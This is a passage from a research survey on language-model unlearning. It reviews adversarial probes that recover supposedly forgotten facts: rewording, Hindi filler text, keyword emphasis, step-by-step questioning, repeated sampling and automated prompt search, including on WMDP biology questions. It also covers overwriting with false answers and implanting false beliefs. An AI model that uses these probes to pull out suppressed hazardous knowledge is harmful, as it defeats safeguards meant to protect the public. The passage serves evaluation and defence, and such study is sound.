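The failure might itself reveal information about the forget set, though nobody seems to have tried to use it that way. An unlearned model might, for example, repeat "Lima" from a false biography of Quintela 90% of the time but "Lisbon" from a true biography only 50% of the time, while the reference model repeats each city 90% of the time. The false biography alone would show no difference between the models, but the two biographies together would identify Lisbon as the answer that unlearning had penalized, which is information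 the reference model doesn't contain. The comparison would work only for methods that do partial damage, as NPO does, because a model that could repeat neither city would show no difference between the two.

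## Recovering forgotten answers by rewording, sampling and automated search

A false premise contradicts the forgotten fact, but it also adds text to the prompt, repeats the subject's name and often changes the form of the question. Any of these additional changes might bring back a suppressed answer on its own. Researchers have tried most of them separately on unlearned models. They have also sampled many answers to one question and used programs to search for prompts that recover the answer.

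### Rewording the question

Early tests of unlearning mostly used plain questions or multiple choice. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) added a wider range of prompts in a benchmark about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. It has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial probes of nine kinds. One kind puts a command to answer before the question, and another adds an encouraging phrase after it. Others give the model a role to play, or reverse the question by giving facts about the person and asking for the name. After unlearning, models revealed more in response to the adversarial probes and the fill-in-the-blank sentences than to plain questions.

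GPT-4 wrote the probes from Wikipedia pages, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that Llama 3 8B could answer before unlearning. A wrong answer from that model after unlearning is therefore a real change. But questions with easily guessed answers would also pass this filter, and, as with the Harry Potter books, there is no reference model. So the benchmark can show that plain questions miss some recoverable answers, but not how many of those answers are guesses.

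*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) compared four ways of asking about 200 prominent people. To test whether a model knows that Stephen King was born in 1947, the first three formats use a plain question, a blank to fill in or a multiple-choice list. In the fourth, the model has to spell the answer one character at a time, so it can't use the tokens that unlearning made less probable. The table shows how much unlearning lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B, as a percentage of its original value.

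| Method | Facts tested | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Forget set | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| Refusal training | Retain set | 48.1 | 29.1 | 5.3 | 13.9 |
| NPO | Forget set | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| NPO | Retain set | 6.4 | 21.3 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

Refusal training used question-and-answer pairs, and its effect nearly vanished on multiple-choice questions. Even with plain questions, it lowered the probability of right answers in the retain set by 48.1%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse questions of that style. NPO used ordinary text and affected the forget set much more than the retain set. But it lowered the probability of words such as "1947" far more than the probability of the letter "A", which suggests that much of the knowledge remained in the model.

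Ye and colleagues had no reference model, but the retain set at least shows general damage. On Mistral-7B, NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 79.5% in the forget set and by 71.6% in the retain set, so very little of the drop in the forget set was specific to the facts NPO was meant to remove.

Multiple choice also makes guessing easier. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) wrote open and four-option multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts. After RMU, Gemma-2-2B answered 7.3% of the open questions and 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.2% and 22.8% correctly. Only Gemma's result suggests knowledge that didn't show up in the open answers, because Llama's 22.8% is no better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

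The exact wording of a question also matters. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning, but far fewer on rephrased questions about the same claims. Fill-in-the-blank questions were among the formats least affected by unlearning in that study, but NPO had its largest effect on them in the Llama experiment above, so no single format is reliably the best probe.

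A false presupposition also changes the form of a question. A model trained to refuse "Where was Marta Quintela born?" might mention Lisbon when asked "Does Marta Quintela regret being born in Lima?" just because the form is new. A fairer comparison would use a question of the same form without the false claim, such as "Does Marta Quintela miss the city where she was born?"

### Adding irrelevant text

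Adding unrelated text to a question can bring back a forgotten answer. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before them. Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Hindi filler raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%. No other unlearning method showed a comparable gain.

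This is one of the cleanest recoveries in the literature. The study had no reference model, but the filler contains no hint about biology, and luck can't plausibly explain a rise of about 27 points on a benchmark with more than a thousand biology questions. Picking the best of ten or so rewordings couldn't explain it either. The cause is still unknown, but Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi text into tokens may disrupt whatever ELM learned to do.

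The failures to recover anything are harder to interpret. The RMU model also scored about 30% on the original questions, but only 40% of its replies were one of the letters A to D, and about 40% of those were right. The researchers gave every other reply the chance score of 25%, so the total was roughly $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.31$. They also scored each model on the letter to which it assigned the highest probability, regardless of what it wrote. The two scores agreed closely, which suggests that the malformed replies were not hiding correct answers.

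Four of the methods that resisted rewording also lowered the model's accuracy on a short version of MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, so their resistance may come partly from general damage to the model. RMU and two others resisted rewording without that loss, so they are more likely to have removed the knowledge, although a different prompt might still recover it.

A false premise is extra text as well, which is another reason to compare it with a harmless sentence of the same length.

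### Repeating the keywords

Filler changes the prompt without drawing attention to any part of the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, did the opposite and emphasized the words that mattered most. Their tool, unPact, finds those words by deleting one token of the prompt at a time and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes. For a token $x_i$ in the prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the contribution is

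$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y),$$

where $LP$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose "Lisbon" has a log-probability of −0.5 after the full question and −2.5 when "Quintela" is missing. The contribution of "Quintela" is then 2.0. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the keywords.

When asked what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted from April 2023, the model answered 6.5% before unlearning and relied on keywords including "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it answered 7% and relied on other words. Across six unlearning methods, the keywords for questions about news stayed similar in 69.6% of cases where the model still answered correctly, but in 35.4% of cases where it no longer did. The gap was smaller for Harry Potter (49.6% and 28.2%) and smaller still for WMDP (24.3% and 18.0%).

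Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords, where "focus" means the effect of deleting a word, not the network's internal attention weights. Their comparison only weakly supports this conclusion. For a forgotten fact, they compare the keywords for the old, correct answer with those for a new, wrong one. Different answers would often depend on different words anyway, so the shift in keywords could be a result of the wrong answer instead of its cause. In WMDP, the keywords also changed in about three quarters of the cases where the answer stayed correct.

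Their recovery experiment is a better test because it changes the focus and measures the effect. They added a sentence such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern", using keywords from the model before unlearning. On average, this recovered 51.2% of the forgotten answers about news, 30.7% about Harry Potter and 54.4% in WMDP. Sampling several answers without the added sentence recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%, respectively.

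The study had no reference model to show how many of the recovered WMDP answers were guesses. The researchers also tried different subsets of the keywords, which gave the model more attempts at each question. Three keywords have seven non-empty subsets, and a model that picked independently at random from four options would be right at least once in seven tries about 87% of the time ($1 - 0.75^7$). Real attempts are not fully independent, but the WMDP figure could still consist largely of guesses. The results for news and Harry Potter are more convincing because those questions had no options to choose from.

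If emphasis works, it could explain any success with false premises. The prompt "Quintela was born in Lima. Where was Quintela born?" repeats "Quintela" and "born", the two words most likely to lead to the forgotten city, and this repetition alone might restore the answer. To test this, a researcher could replace the premise with "Your answer should focus on Quintela and born". If that sentence recovers "Lisbon" as often as the false premise does, the contradiction does not help recovery.

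### Asking step by step

An unlearned model may fail to give the central fact but still answer related questions. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Sleek to find such cases. Sleek starts with a question whose answer was unlearned, such as where Harry Potter studied. A second model that can still answer the question explains the answer step by step, and Sleek turns each step into a new question. It then discards near-duplicates, and people remove irrelevant questions. The unlearned model is asked the remaining questions, which might include where Harry's dormitory was or what subjects he took.

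The researchers divide the prompts into three main types by the replies they get. A direct prompt gets the fact itself, an indirect prompt gets related information that hints at it, and an implied prompt gets a reply from which the fact follows. They score direct and indirect prompts by searching the replies for keywords such as "Hogwarts", and use a GPT model to judge implied prompts.

Some of the published replies are clear evidence of stored knowledge. A model unlearned with the Opt-Out method refused to say which school Harry Potter attended, but when asked about students in his house, it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. The question mentioned neither, and nobody would guess those names. In another case, researchers asked a model for the name of the school where Harry was sorted. It replied that it had no information on a school called "Hogwarts", a name that was not in the question.

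The percentages are less reliable. According to the abstract, 62.5% of the prompts retrieved forgotten Harry Potter facts from a Llama model unlearned with a later version of WHP. In the results, 62.5% is the success rate of direct prompts against Llama after Opt-Out, and the rate for all prompts is 43%. The rates for WHP are 27.5% for direct prompts on the forget set and 34% overall. The abstract probably names the wrong method, because its other figure, 50% for wrongly suppressed knowledge, also matches the Opt-Out results for direct prompts.

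The scoring has problems too. Some questions, such as "Who started their education at Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry?", already contain a keyword, so a model that merely repeats it could count as leaking it. Sinha and colleagues also report a 100% failure rate for RMU, although its printed reply about Platform 9¾ is a long list of frogs, birds and foxes. Gibberish shows that the model is damaged but reveals nothing about Harry Potter. The study has no reference model, so the best evidence is individual replies that contain specific names absent from the prompt.

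### Sampling many answers

A model may still store an answer that is no longer its most probable output. Most benchmarks would miss it because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Even a small chance of drawing the answer's first token can be enough to recover the whole answer, because the remaining tokens often follow with high probability.

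Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k. Each reply gets a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and the metric is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ replies:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right].$$

If each reply simply counts as a leak or not, leak@k is the probability of at least one leak in $k$ tries. To estimate it, the researchers draw $n$ replies, count the number $c$ that leak, and calculate

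$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ replies that contain no leak.

Suppose a model gives 200 replies about Quintela's birthplace and two of them say "Lisbon". The estimated chance that at least one of $k$ replies reveals the answer is 1% for $k = 1$ and about 10% for $k = 10$. For $k = 128$, the chance that none does is $(72 \times 71)/(200 \times 199) \approx 0.13$, so the estimate is 87%. Depending on $k$, the same model appears either to have almost completely forgotten the fact or to usually reveal it.

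This is the only probe in the group that researchers have systematically tested on a reference model. The table shows the percentage of TOFU questions on which each model leaked the answer, and adds four unlearning methods to the earlier comparison of NPO with the reference model.

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
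| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

More samples make the residual knowledge in NPO easier to see, as its leak rate rises from 3.7 to 12.3 percentage points above the reference model's. They also reverse the order of LoUK and BLUR-NPO. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single reply, but slightly more often across 128 replies. With 128 replies, LoUK's average leak rate is close to the reference model's, but the two models may leak different answers.

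RULE, the researchers' own method, samples replies from the model during unlearning, adds leaking replies to the forget set and trains against them. The researchers present its low score as success, but the reference model scores far higher by guessing. RULE's model may have learned to avoid the true answers or to decline questions about these authors. Either way, it differs from the reference model far more than NPO's model does, and more samples alone can't show whether it still stores the facts.

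The results also depend on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, and top-p limits its choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of $p$. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with more samples, even at a temperature of 1. If top-p always excludes the first token of the answer, drawing more samples won't recover it. A researcher who reports that sampling recovered nothing should also report the settings.

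These counts can easily include guesses, as one question about a news article shows. It asked for the new number of a bus route, previously 666, to the Polish town of Hel. Three unlearned models gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples, but so did a reference model that had never trained on the article. A number close to the old one is a sensible guess, so the unlearned models' correct answers are very weak evidence that they retained the article.

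### Searching for prompts automatically

A program can also use failed prompts to guide its next attempts, rather than repeating one prompt. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes the search loop that Gupta and colleagues later used with their eight kinds of prompt. After each round, the program keeps the prompts whose replies the judge scored highest and has the prompt-writing model revise them, heavily if the score was low and only slightly if it was high. It stops at the first success or after five rounds, by which time it may have tried 4,220 prompts on one question.

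The table shows the percentage of questions whose answers were recovered using each of three methods: the original question, 1,000 random samples and the search. The TOFU results cover 400 questions, and the WMDP results cover 100 biology questions.

| Test and method | Original question | 1,000 samples | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.25 | 60.0 |
| TOFU, NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
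| TOFU, RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.5 |
| TOFU, gradient difference | 0.0 | 1.75 | 8.25 |
| WMDP, refusal training | 32.0 | 66.0 | 93.0 |
| WMDP, UNDIAL | 26.0 | 51.0 | 85.0 |
| WMDP, SimNPO | 22.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 |

The search reached 60% on TOFU and 93% on WMDP, the highest rates in the study. It beat sampling in every comparison, but it could make about four times as many attempts. Resistance to one kind of probe also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. RMU on TOFU almost never leaked in 1,000 samples, but the search succeeded on one question in six.

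It is unclear how much of this is recovered knowledge, because the results include no reference model. The prompt writer is also given the true answer. It is instructed not to reveal that answer, but in one example, where the answer was Karachi, it asked how Hina Ameen's "upbringing in Karachi" had shaped her work. The unlearned model had already named Karachi in reply to the plain question, so it probably did hold the fact, but the judge missed that leak. The later replies that scored as successes add no further evidence, because the model could have copied the city from the prompt.

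Some of the printed TOFU successes are weaker. One question asked which genre the invented author Behrouz Rohani specializes in, and the recorded answer is Star Wars. The successful prompt asked which "universe" his writing enchants, which makes Star Wars a natural guess. Another successful prompt produced the answer that Rajeev Majumdar's novels take place in South Asia, which his name alone suggests. A reference model might also give such answers after thousands of attempts.

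WMDP is even more vulnerable to this problem because the program only has to make the right letter the most probable of four. It is given the right letter and, after every attempt, the probability of each option. With that feedback, it might steer even a model without the knowledge to the right answer, as Chen and colleagues' input search did on TOFU. A score of 93% therefore needs to be compared with the score of a model that lacks the knowledge.

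The rule for judging a leak also has a large effect on the measured rate. Rybak and colleagues count a leak only if the answer contains a full name or a close paraphrase. By that rule, RMU leaked on 16.5% of TOFU questions, the second-lowest rate among seven methods. Gupta and colleagues used a much lower threshold and reported 84.3% for RMU, the highest rate among their four methods. The two studies used different models and forget sets, but the size of the gap suggests that the scoring rule accounts for much of it.

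In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) present LURK, a method that automatically searches for text to add at the end of a prompt instead of rewriting the whole question. They report that with these suffixes, models that seemed to have forgotten Harry Potter still leaked distinctive details. Such details are better evidence than familiar names because a model is less likely to guess them. But a suffix can itself contain clues, and there is no practical reference model for Harry Potter for measuring how much those clues help.

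An automated search could also discover false premises by itself. The tricks that the REBEL instructions suggest to the prompt writer include "opposite day", a game in which people say the reverse of what they mean. For multiple-choice questions, the instructions tell the prompt writer to argue against the wrong option that the unlearned model currently selects. This is almost the reverse of a false premise, and it gives away part of the answer, because ruling out a wrong option makes the right one easier to guess.

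## Unlearning by teaching false answers

Overwriting puts false statements into the training data instead of the prompt. If an overwritten model replies that Marta Quintela was born in Lima, it may be repeating a false answer from its unlearning data. This affects how a researcher should choose a false premise and interpret the reply.

### How overwriting works

The developer generates a false answer to each forget-set question, usually with a language model, and then trains the target model to give that answer. Methods differ in how they choose the false answers and in whether they also train against the true ones.

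In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a separate language model write several "inverted facts" for each answer to be forgotten. They scored how well the original model could complete each one from its opening words, and kept those with the highest or lowest scores. They then trained the model on these in the ordinary way, without a retain set or any penalty on the true answer. They suggest, by analogy with information overload in people, that contradictory facts make a model hesitate and drop its original belief, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

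AltPO does penalize the true answer. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, have the original model write five plausible alternatives to each answer. With $x$ for the question, $y_a$ for a false answer and $y_f$ for the true one, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f \mid x)}\right) + w\,L_{\text{retain}} .$$

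Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $w$ are settings. The loss falls as the false answer gains probability relative to the true one. Because the loss depends only on this gap, training could in principle reduce it by raising the false answer's probability while leaving the true answer's unchanged.

Reasoning models need a further step because they write out their working before they answer, and the forgotten fact may appear there. In *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026), the model writes a false answer and then reasoning that leads to it. After a warm-up on this material, the current model answers the forget-set questions again in each round of training. Training treats these new replies as worse than the prepared false ones, so it continues to target whatever the model still reveals.

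Li, Chen and Ding tested CiPO on 260 questions about public figures, with half of them in the forget set. Correct answers to the forget set fell from 80.0% to 31.8%, and a score for leaks in the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44. A method that trained only the final answer to be a refusal cut correct answers further, to 5.4%, but its leak score was still 0.64. They used no reference model, so some of CiPO's remaining correct answers could be guesses. They also warn that leaks may persist under adversarial prompts.

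### Whether the false answer displaces the true one

Training on false answers alone seems to leave the true ones largely in place. When Mekala and colleagues removed the penalty on the true answer, Forget Quality on the 400-question TOFU forget set dropped from 0.74 to about $10^{-12}$. Ordinary training on the false answers scored even lower, about $10^{-15}$. CiPO's warm-up, which trains only on false answers and the reasoning behind them, also produced almost no forgetting on a version of TOFU with reasoning.

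MEOW is an exception. It also trains only on false answers, but Gu and colleagues report a Forget Quality of 0.63 on the same forget set with the same Llama 2 model. They may have trained the model harder, since its score on other questions fell from 0.62 to 0.51, while that score stayed at 0.63 in Mekala and colleagues' version.

Forget Quality may also overstate how much knowledge this kind of training removes, because overwriting can raise the truth ratio without making the right answer less probable. In the Carmen Montenegro example, raising the probability of the wrong answers from 0.15 to 0.6 would move the ratio from 0.25 to 1 and leave the right answer at 0.6. Both can be that high because the figures are per-token averages. A good Forget Quality score is therefore weaker evidence of removal after overwriting than after a method that only lowers the probability of the right answer.

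A model's confidence also doesn't reveal whether the true answer is gone. Mekala and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to their responses on forget-set questions. It was 0.99 before unlearning, 0.87 after AltPO with one false answer per question, and 0.89 for the reference model, which was making answers up. Confident false answers are therefore to be expected both from a model that never knew the fact and from one trained to hide it.

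### One fact and three candidate answers

Suppose a developer has trained a model to say that Quintela was born in Lima. She was actually born in Lisbon. Porto is a plausible city that appears in neither her biography nor the overwriting data.

If the developer trained the model to say that Quintela was born in Lima, the premise "Quintela was born in Lima" no longer conflicts with the model's latest training. The model will probably accept the premise whether or not its weights still encode the true answer, Lisbon, and so will the reference model. A researcher who doesn't know which false answers the developer used could pick the same one by accident and mistake the model's acceptance for forgetting.

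The premise "Quintela was born in Porto" contradicts both the true answer, Lisbon, and the implanted one, Lima. If the model corrects it to Lima, it has learned the implanted answer, but the reply doesn't show whether it still knows the true one. A correction to Lisbon would be evidence that the model retains the original fact, though the implanted answer makes that reply less likely.

A better prompt rules out the implanted answer without offering a replacement: "Quintela was not born in Lima. Where was she born?" A model that still stores Lisbon as her birthplace may then give that answer. But a model without the fact may also guess Lisbon, so the researcher needs to compare the probability of Lisbon with that of Porto. The table gives invented probabilities for the reply to this prompt.

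| Model | Lisbon | Lima | Porto | Lisbon ÷ Porto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten, Lisbon still stored | 24% | 45% | 4% | 6 |
| Overwritten, Lisbon gone | 9% | 45% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Reference model | 12% | 2% | 8% | 1.5 |

Comparing the probabilities of Lisbon and Porto distinguishes the two overwritten models, even though both still output Lima 45% of the time. The ratio of Lisbon's probability to Porto's is four times as high in the first model as in the reference model, which gives a $D$ of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The second model has a $D$ of 0.

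Real overwriting methods make this comparison harder. AltPO uses five plausible false answers per question, and a model would be likely to generate Porto as one of them. If Porto was among the five, training has raised its probability, and comparing it with Lisbon will not show that the model still stores Lisbon. The researcher therefore needs the developer's list of false answers, or at least several comparison cities.

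The penalty on the true answer can also push the probability of Lisbon below its level in the reference model. If a model suggests Porto, Braga and Coimbra but never Lisbon, the omission reveals which answer it was trained to unlearn.

### Challenging an implanted answer

The closest experiments come from research on implanting false facts, where a model "believes" a statement if it behaves as if the statement were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a false fact: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and further training on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true. To challenge the models, they told them in one test that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns.

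The models trained on documents mostly kept their false answers, and some tried to persuade the second model. The prompted models often abandoned theirs, and the direct edits did poorly throughout. Very implausible facts held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

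The original knowledge can survive alongside an implanted falsehood. A reasoning model trained to treat 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F, sometimes brought up both temperatures. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice and then settled on 450°F, but its final answer showed no sign of the older knowledge. Baking temperatures appear all over the web, though, so a fact from one short biography might not survive as well.

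Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers to use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. In models trained on documents, the classifiers usually labeled the implanted fact true and the original false. The results were much the same for models given only a system prompt. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so those models still contained the original fact. A "false" label therefore doesn't show that a fact is gone from the model.

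Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used questions with a true premise that a model must contradict to keep its implanted belief. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To test it, they mentioned that the city is on the Atlantic coast and asked which ferries offer the best view of the skyline. They also challenged the model twice in conversation, first asking whether it was sure and then insisting that authoritative references contradicted its answer.

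Models trained on documents about a single fact resisted these challenges better than a model trained to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. But the study only measures how often the false belief survives, so it doesn't show how often the true fact returns. In the push-back test, the judge gives the same label to replies that endorse the true fact ("She was born in Lisbon") and replies that only reject the false one ("She was not born in Lima"). And when the question states the true fact, a model can copy it instead of recalling it.

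The same problem affects a definition from research on editing single facts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit superficial if certain text placed before the prompt brings back the old answer. The text may be an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it or a question that contains it. For Quintela, all three would mention Lisbon, so a reference model might also answer Lisbon. Denying Lima is a weaker cue for the old answer, but it doesn't supply that answer.

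### Unlearning the falsehood

A researcher can also teach a model false facts, unlearn them, and see what answers replace them. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (*RESTOR*, 2024) collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, such as one in which Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Llama 3 8B initially answered 65.8% of the questions about the facts correctly. Training on the false passages lowered this to 44.5% in the worst case, when each passage also contained true facts about unrelated subjects. The researchers then unlearned the false passages without showing the model any correct ones.

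NPO brought accuracy back to 63.9%. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 38.0%. A third method, which pushes the model's predictions away from those of the corrupted model, left it at 44.7%. The next table gives the percentage of answers of each kind after unlearning, for a slightly milder corruption. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly before the false training and incorrectly after it.

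| Unlearning method | Original answer returns | New wrong answer | False answer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| Pushing predictions away | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 |

This is the clearest evidence that a model can give a false answer while the true one is still in its weights. It also shows that facts can remain in a model even when one method fails to recover them. After gradient ascent, most replies were new errors, but NPO recovered most of the facts from the same corrupted model.

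Recovery was easier in this experiment than it might be elsewhere, because Rezaei and colleagues implanted the false facts with LoRA, which normally freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The unlearning adjusted the same added weights, so it was also unlikely to erase the original facts. Overwriting that changes all the weights could do more lasting damage. Some recovered answers may also be guesses, since well-known properties such as citizenship came back most often, while causes of death and awards mostly did not.

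In a harsher test, the researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the people, so that every "John" might become "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. If the original weights were frozen here too, they still contained the facts, and all three methods failed to recover them.

### The case for overwriting, and what it costs

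The main argument for overwriting is that the model still gives fluent replies. Gradient methods can leave it producing gibberish about the forgotten subject, and consistent refusals reveal which subjects the developer wanted to hide. Mekala and colleagues used a judge model to rate whether replies about forgotten TOFU authors were sensible and relevant to the question. With the largest forget set, AltPO scored 0.86 and NPO 0.20. Gu and colleagues call overwriting "soft unlearning" and consider it better for users than blank or stock replies. But fluency doesn't protect the forgotten answers, since the automated attacks on TOFU succeeded about as often against AltPO as against NPO.

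*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* argues against teaching false answers, using RWKU's questions about famous people. It defines Retain Cost as the accuracy lost on the retain set divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set, so a value of 1 means that accuracy fell equally on both sets. It also uses the HaluEval benchmark to test whether models fabricate content on subjects outside the unlearning. The last two columns give the percentage of results without fabrication.

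| Method | Retain Cost, Llama 3 8B | Retain Cost, Mistral 7B | HaluEval, Llama 3 8B | HaluEval, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 65.7 | 77.2 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| Training on false answers only | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38.2 | 70.6 |

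Both overwriting methods did more damage than the others on every measure. Refusal training's gain on Llama probably reflects a general tendency to refuse, which raises HaluEval scores. The study's Hallucination Cost is the drop on HaluEval divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set. On Llama, it was 0.40 for AltPO and 0.08 for NPO. An overwritten model's false answer about one person may therefore reflect a general tendency to make things up. Similarly, Rezaei and colleagues found that teaching false facts about their 50 people also lowered accuracy on the same kinds of fact about other people.

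The study attributes the Retain Cost partly to false facts that contradict each other. One training passage may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing, and another in Tokyo. Other conflicts are harder to spot, such as when separate changes to his father and grandfather produce an impossible family. To look for the effect, the researchers computed each passage's gradient, the direction in which it would move the weights, and compared passages in pairs. Nearly half the pairs of false passages had opposing gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages.

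They then wrote one consistent false biography for each person and generated 500 passages from it. The opposing pairs almost disappeared. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% for the inconsistent passages, while retain accuracy hardly changed (56.6% and 57.2%). Assuming both models started from the accuracies in the main experiment, Retain Cost dropped from about 0.80 to 0.65. That is still roughly twice NPO's, so contradictions explain only part of the damage.

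The researchers conclude that even a few conflicting passages undermine unlearning, because forgetting improved only when they removed all of them. The costs support this conclusion less clearly. With 90% consistent passages, the model forgot less but also retained more, and its Retain Cost, calculated the same way, was 0.69.

A consistent false biography is also more convincing, which is a serious drawback when the subject is a real person. Mekala and colleagues therefore prefer several conflicting answers. With ten false answers per question, AltPO's average confidence fell to 0.65, and a developer could then have the system withhold low-confidence replies. But the reference model's confidence was 0.89, so unusually low confidence would show which subjects had been forgotten, and withholding those replies would bring back the refusals that reveal unlearning.

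## Relearning as a test for stored knowledge

A model trained to refuse or give a false answer may keep doing so whatever the prompt contains. Unlearning often teaches a model to reply "I do not know" or produce noise when a certain subject comes up, and a researcher with access to the weights can undo this with a little further training. If the weights still hold Marta Quintela's birthplace, the model may name Lisbon again after training on other subjects. That training can't restore the fact if the weights no longer hold it, because the new data doesn't mention where she was born.

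### The condition for a valid test

This argument holds only if the new training data neither states nor implies the tested fact. After training on "Quintela was born in Lisbon", a model will name Lisbon whether or not it had forgotten her birthplace. The two statements about her brother would also invalidate the test, because together they imply the city. The best check is to train the reference model on the same data. The evidence of residual knowledge is then $A_U - A_R$, where $A_U$ and $A_R$ are the accuracies of the unlearned and reference models on the tested facts after this training.

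Some recent tests don't meet the condition. *BLADE* (2026) trains unlearned models on the TOFU forget set and reports that this weakens unlearning for both its own method and a rival, PDU. Because the training data contains the answers, the result can't show whether the models had kept that knowledge or learned it anew. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also trains on the forget set, but it compares how quickly models recover and includes a reference model. Its method, DareU, relearned more slowly than gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, but faster than the reference model, which suggests that DareU left some knowledge behind.

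### Splitting the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around this condition. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, not 1949. Unlearning has removed the date only if it would have produced the same weights, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the requirement is

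$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0 ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, apply unlearning to all of them and divide them into five groups of 157. They then train the unlearned model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Because they applied unlearning to all five groups, training on four should weaken whatever hides the facts in the fifth without teaching the model any of them. The table shows their four datasets.

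| Dataset | Facts | When the model learned them | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Original training | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that subjects overlap little | Original training | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Original training | At least 88% |
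| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | A later round of training | Under 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

The experiments covered gradient difference, RMU and a form of overwriting that trains the model on the wrong options of each question, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the further training and the test used multiple-choice questions. The chosen settings reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied to the Years facts strongly enough to lower retain accuracy to 25%, the model still recovered most of the held-out dates.

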